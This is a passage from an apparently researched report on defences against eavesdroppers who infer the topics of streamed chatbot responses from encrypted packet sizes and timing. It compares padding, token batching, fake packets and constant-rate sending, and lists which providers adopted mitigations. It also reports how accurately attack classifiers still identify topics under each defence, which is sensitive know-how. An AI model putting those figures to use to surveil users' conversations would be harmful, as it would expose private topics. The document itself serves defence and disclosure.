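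Random padding makes the group sizes less exact, but it still averages out in the total, as Dyer and colleagues observed on web traffic. Suppose a server adds a random 0 to 32 bytes to each of 200 one-token messages. The padding totals 3,200 bytes on average and typically varies by about 135 bytes. An observer who counts the messages can subtract 3,200 and estimate the length of a 900-character answer to within about 15%.

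A server can hide the groups by padding the whole message instead of each token. Wei and colleagues considered two versions:

- With constant padding, every message carries 1,024 bytes, enough for the longest group of tokens. Accuracy falls to 2%, which is chance, and the payload grows 230-fold.
- With random padding of up to 48 bytes per message, accuracy for two forms of speculative decoding drops close to chance. For REST, which draws its guesses from a database, it drops from 100% to 27%. The payload grows five- to eightfold.

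The factor of 230 overstates how much each message would grow, because it compares 1,024 bytes of padded text with an average text of fewer than five bytes and leaves out the wrapper. If the wrapper takes 150 bytes, as it did for Claude 3 in 2024, each message becomes about 7.6 times as large. A response of 300 messages would carry about 307,000 bytes of padded text, and more than 90% of web pages are larger than that. The extra data per user is modest, though a provider would have to send it with every response.

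Even constant padding hides only the sizes of messages. An observer can still time the messages and count them to learn how many steps the model took.

### Batching tokens

Sending several tokens together hides their individual lengths and leaves fewer timing gaps to measure. A chatbot server only has to collect tokens for a moment before sending them. Web traffic has no close equivalent, because a browser usually can't wait for several objects and receive them as one.

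McDonald and Bar Or simulated batching by adding up the sizes and times of consecutive packets in their recordings. Batches of five tokens removed most of the risk for most of the models they tried, but the AUPRC for OpenAI's GPT-4o mini fell only from 98.2% to 94.8%. They don't know why GPT-4o mini was an exception.

The simulation seems to overstate how well batching protects LLM streams. The attack still scored about 99% on Alibaba's models and 91.2% on Claude 3 Haiku, although these services already sent four to six tokens at a time. This may be because the simulated batches always had the same number of tokens, while a real server may send larger batches when the text is easy, which gives the classifier another clue.

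Wei and colleagues combined the tokens from up to 20 steps of speculative decoding. The share of questions they could identify changed as follows:

| Method | One step per message | 20 steps per message |
|---|---|---|
| LADE | 65% | 9.2% |
| BiLD | 49.2% | 11.2% |
| REST | 100% | 52% |

All three stayed well above the 2% expected from guessing. The models that Pouryousef and colleagues measured produced tokens 19 to 52 milliseconds apart, so a user would wait an extra 0.1 to 0.2 seconds for a batch of five tokens and 0.4 to 1 second for a batch of 20. The user would hardly notice the shorter delay, but the longer one makes the text arrive in visible jumps.

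Wei and colleagues also suggest the opposite of batching, though they have not tested it. The server would send the tokens in each group one at a time, spaced evenly until the next group. It would also have to limit the number of tokens per step and save the rest for later, or the observer could count them.

### Adding fake packets

Packet injection is the LLM version of the dummy packets in WTF-PAD and FRONT. The server sends real tokens without delay and inserts fake ones of plausible sizes at random times. In a simulation by McDonald and Bar Or, this reduced the classifier's AUPRC for OpenAI's GPT-4o mini from 98.1% to 93.3%. Injection typically doubles or triples the traffic.

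The effect varied widely by model. Classifiers that used only packet sizes fell from 90.0% to 72.1% on xAI's Grok 3 mini and from 87.8% to 70.8% on DeepSeek R1 on Microsoft's service, but rose slightly on Gemini 1.5 Flash, from 81.0% to 81.7%. Gemini sent text in large batches, which probably left little detail for the fake packets to obscure. Classifiers that used only timing lost between 3 and 8 points on most models and nothing on Mistral Large, where timing had already revealed little.

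Zhang and colleagues inserted copies of real packets at random positions and tried to recognise ten topics. With up to 20% extra packets, accuracy fell by only two percentage points on average. Larger numbers had a much stronger effect:

| Service and topics | 20% extra packets | 50% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek API, legal | 93.9% | 23.7% | 12.2% |
| DeepSeek API, medical | 98.0% | 22.5% | 14.6% |
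| Chatbot built on GPT-4o, legal | 89.9% | 90.1% | 38.6% |
| Chatbot built on GPT-4o, medical | 95.8% | 82.5% | 32.5% |

The sudden drops in accuracy are hard to interpret because the classifier's training was evidently unstable. In another of these tests, accuracy was 69% with 1% extra packets but 94% with 5%. An attacker could retrain the classifier or choose another design, as the attackers of WTF-PAD did. It is safer to conclude that a few fake packets give almost no protection.

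Injection also leaves the structure of longer tasks visible. Pouryousef and colleagues argue that an effective defence has to change the whole traffic profile because sizes, timing and bursts are correlated. They didn't test padding or fake packets, but their results on teams of agents support the argument, since a classifier without size features still recognised the task more than half the time.

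### Which services have a full defence?

A defence protects users only if it covers the connection they actually use. For *NETECHO*, published in October 2025, Zhang and colleagues sorted LLM services into seven kinds of deployment:

| Deployment | Defence they found |
|---|---|
| Chatbots run by providers of open models, such as DeepSeek | None in some cases |
| APIs of the same providers | Batches of one to three tokens |
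| Chatbots run by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google | Batching and padding to thousands of bytes |
| APIs of the same three companies | Batches of about two tokens |
| Other companies' chatbots built on those APIs | Batching between the companies, none towards the user |
| Chatbots that receive padded text from a service such as Cloudflare | Padding between the companies, none towards the user |
| APIs based on open software such as vLLM | Groups that result from speculative decoding |

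They judged only the three large companies' chatbots to be fully defended. They based this judgement on what the traffic looked like, without attacking these chatbots.

Both kinds of downstream chatbot lose the protection when their software unpacks the text and streams it to the user. To protect that connection, the operator would have to change the message format and the program in the user's browser. Zhang and colleagues note that common frameworks for building chatbots don't support this, and that unexpected fields in an API's messages can break existing programs.

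The survey omits at least one change. It lists only Cloudflare as openly claiming to pad API traffic, but OpenAI had added its obfuscation field by August 2025. The field helps protect programs that connect to OpenAI directly, but not people who use a chatbot that discards the field before passing the text on.

### How providers responded

McDonald and Bar Or began to notify providers of their attack in June 2025 and recorded the following responses by November:

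| Provider | Change | Date |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Random text in an "obfuscation" field | August 2025 |
| xAI | A fix of an unspecified kind | August 2025 |
| Mistral | A new field called "p" with a similar effect | September 2025 |
| Microsoft | An obfuscation field like OpenAI's, for models on its Azure cloud | October 2025 |

Some other providers declined to make changes, for various reasons, and several never answered despite repeated messages. The paper doesn't name them.

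OpenAI's padding field is still on by default, and Anthropic's event formats have no such field, according to the companies' current developer documentation. Anthropic could still be padding at a lower level, since TLS lets a server pad records without visibly changing the messages inside them.

Microsoft advises concerned users to avoid highly sensitive topics on untrusted networks, prefer providers with a defence, turn off streaming where possible and use a virtual private network (VPN). A VPN hides the chatbot's address from the local Wi-Fi operator and mixes chatbot traffic with other programs' traffic. But the packets keep much of their pattern, so Alhazbi and colleagues could still recognise models through a VPN, with a score of 71%. The VPN's operator can also observe the packets.

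### Delay, bandwidth and the reader's patience

Web pages, calls and LLM responses tolerate different costs:

| | Web page | Internet call | Streamed LLM response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra data | Expensive, because pages are already large | Moderate, at 9% to 31% for the padding tested | Large as a percentage but small in bytes, because text is short |
| Extra delay | A few seconds are annoying | Even a fraction of a second disrupts the conversation | A fraction of a second is acceptable, several seconds defeat the purpose of streaming |
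| What equal packet sizes leave visible | Total data, bursts and timing | Mainly the length of the call | Number of messages, their timing and often the groups |

These differences make constant-rate sending more attractive for chatbots than for web pages. Suppose a server sends a 256-byte message every 50 milliseconds, containing new text if there is any and dummy data otherwise. After the text ends, it keeps sending dummy data until the response has lasted a multiple of 10 seconds. With a 150-byte wrapper, each message has room for about 100 characters, far more than most models write in 50 milliseconds. The user would see new text at most 50 milliseconds late and could read the answer while the dummy messages continued. Ten seconds of traffic would total about 51,000 bytes.

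An observer would then learn only the approximate length of the response, provided the server kept exact time. McDonald and Bar Or preferred to test fake packets because these packets don't delay real tokens. For plain text, a delay of 50 milliseconds seems short enough to accept, since it removes both the packet sizes and the gaps between packets that their classifiers used. Images and other large files would need a higher rate, and agents that make many separate requests would still reveal the sequence of their work.

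The simplest alternative is to send the complete answer at once. This removes token lengths, groups and the gaps between them. But at 19 to 52 milliseconds per token, the user would wait about 6 to 16 seconds for a 300-token answer. The observer could still measure the answer's total size and how long it took, the two clues that *Time Will Tell* used to identify the language of a translation. Size is easy to disguise. A 300-token English answer has about 1,350 characters, so if the server rounded every answer up to a multiple of 4,096 bytes, most short and medium answers would appear to be the same size. To disguise the time as well, the server would have to hold back finished answers, making the user wait even longer.
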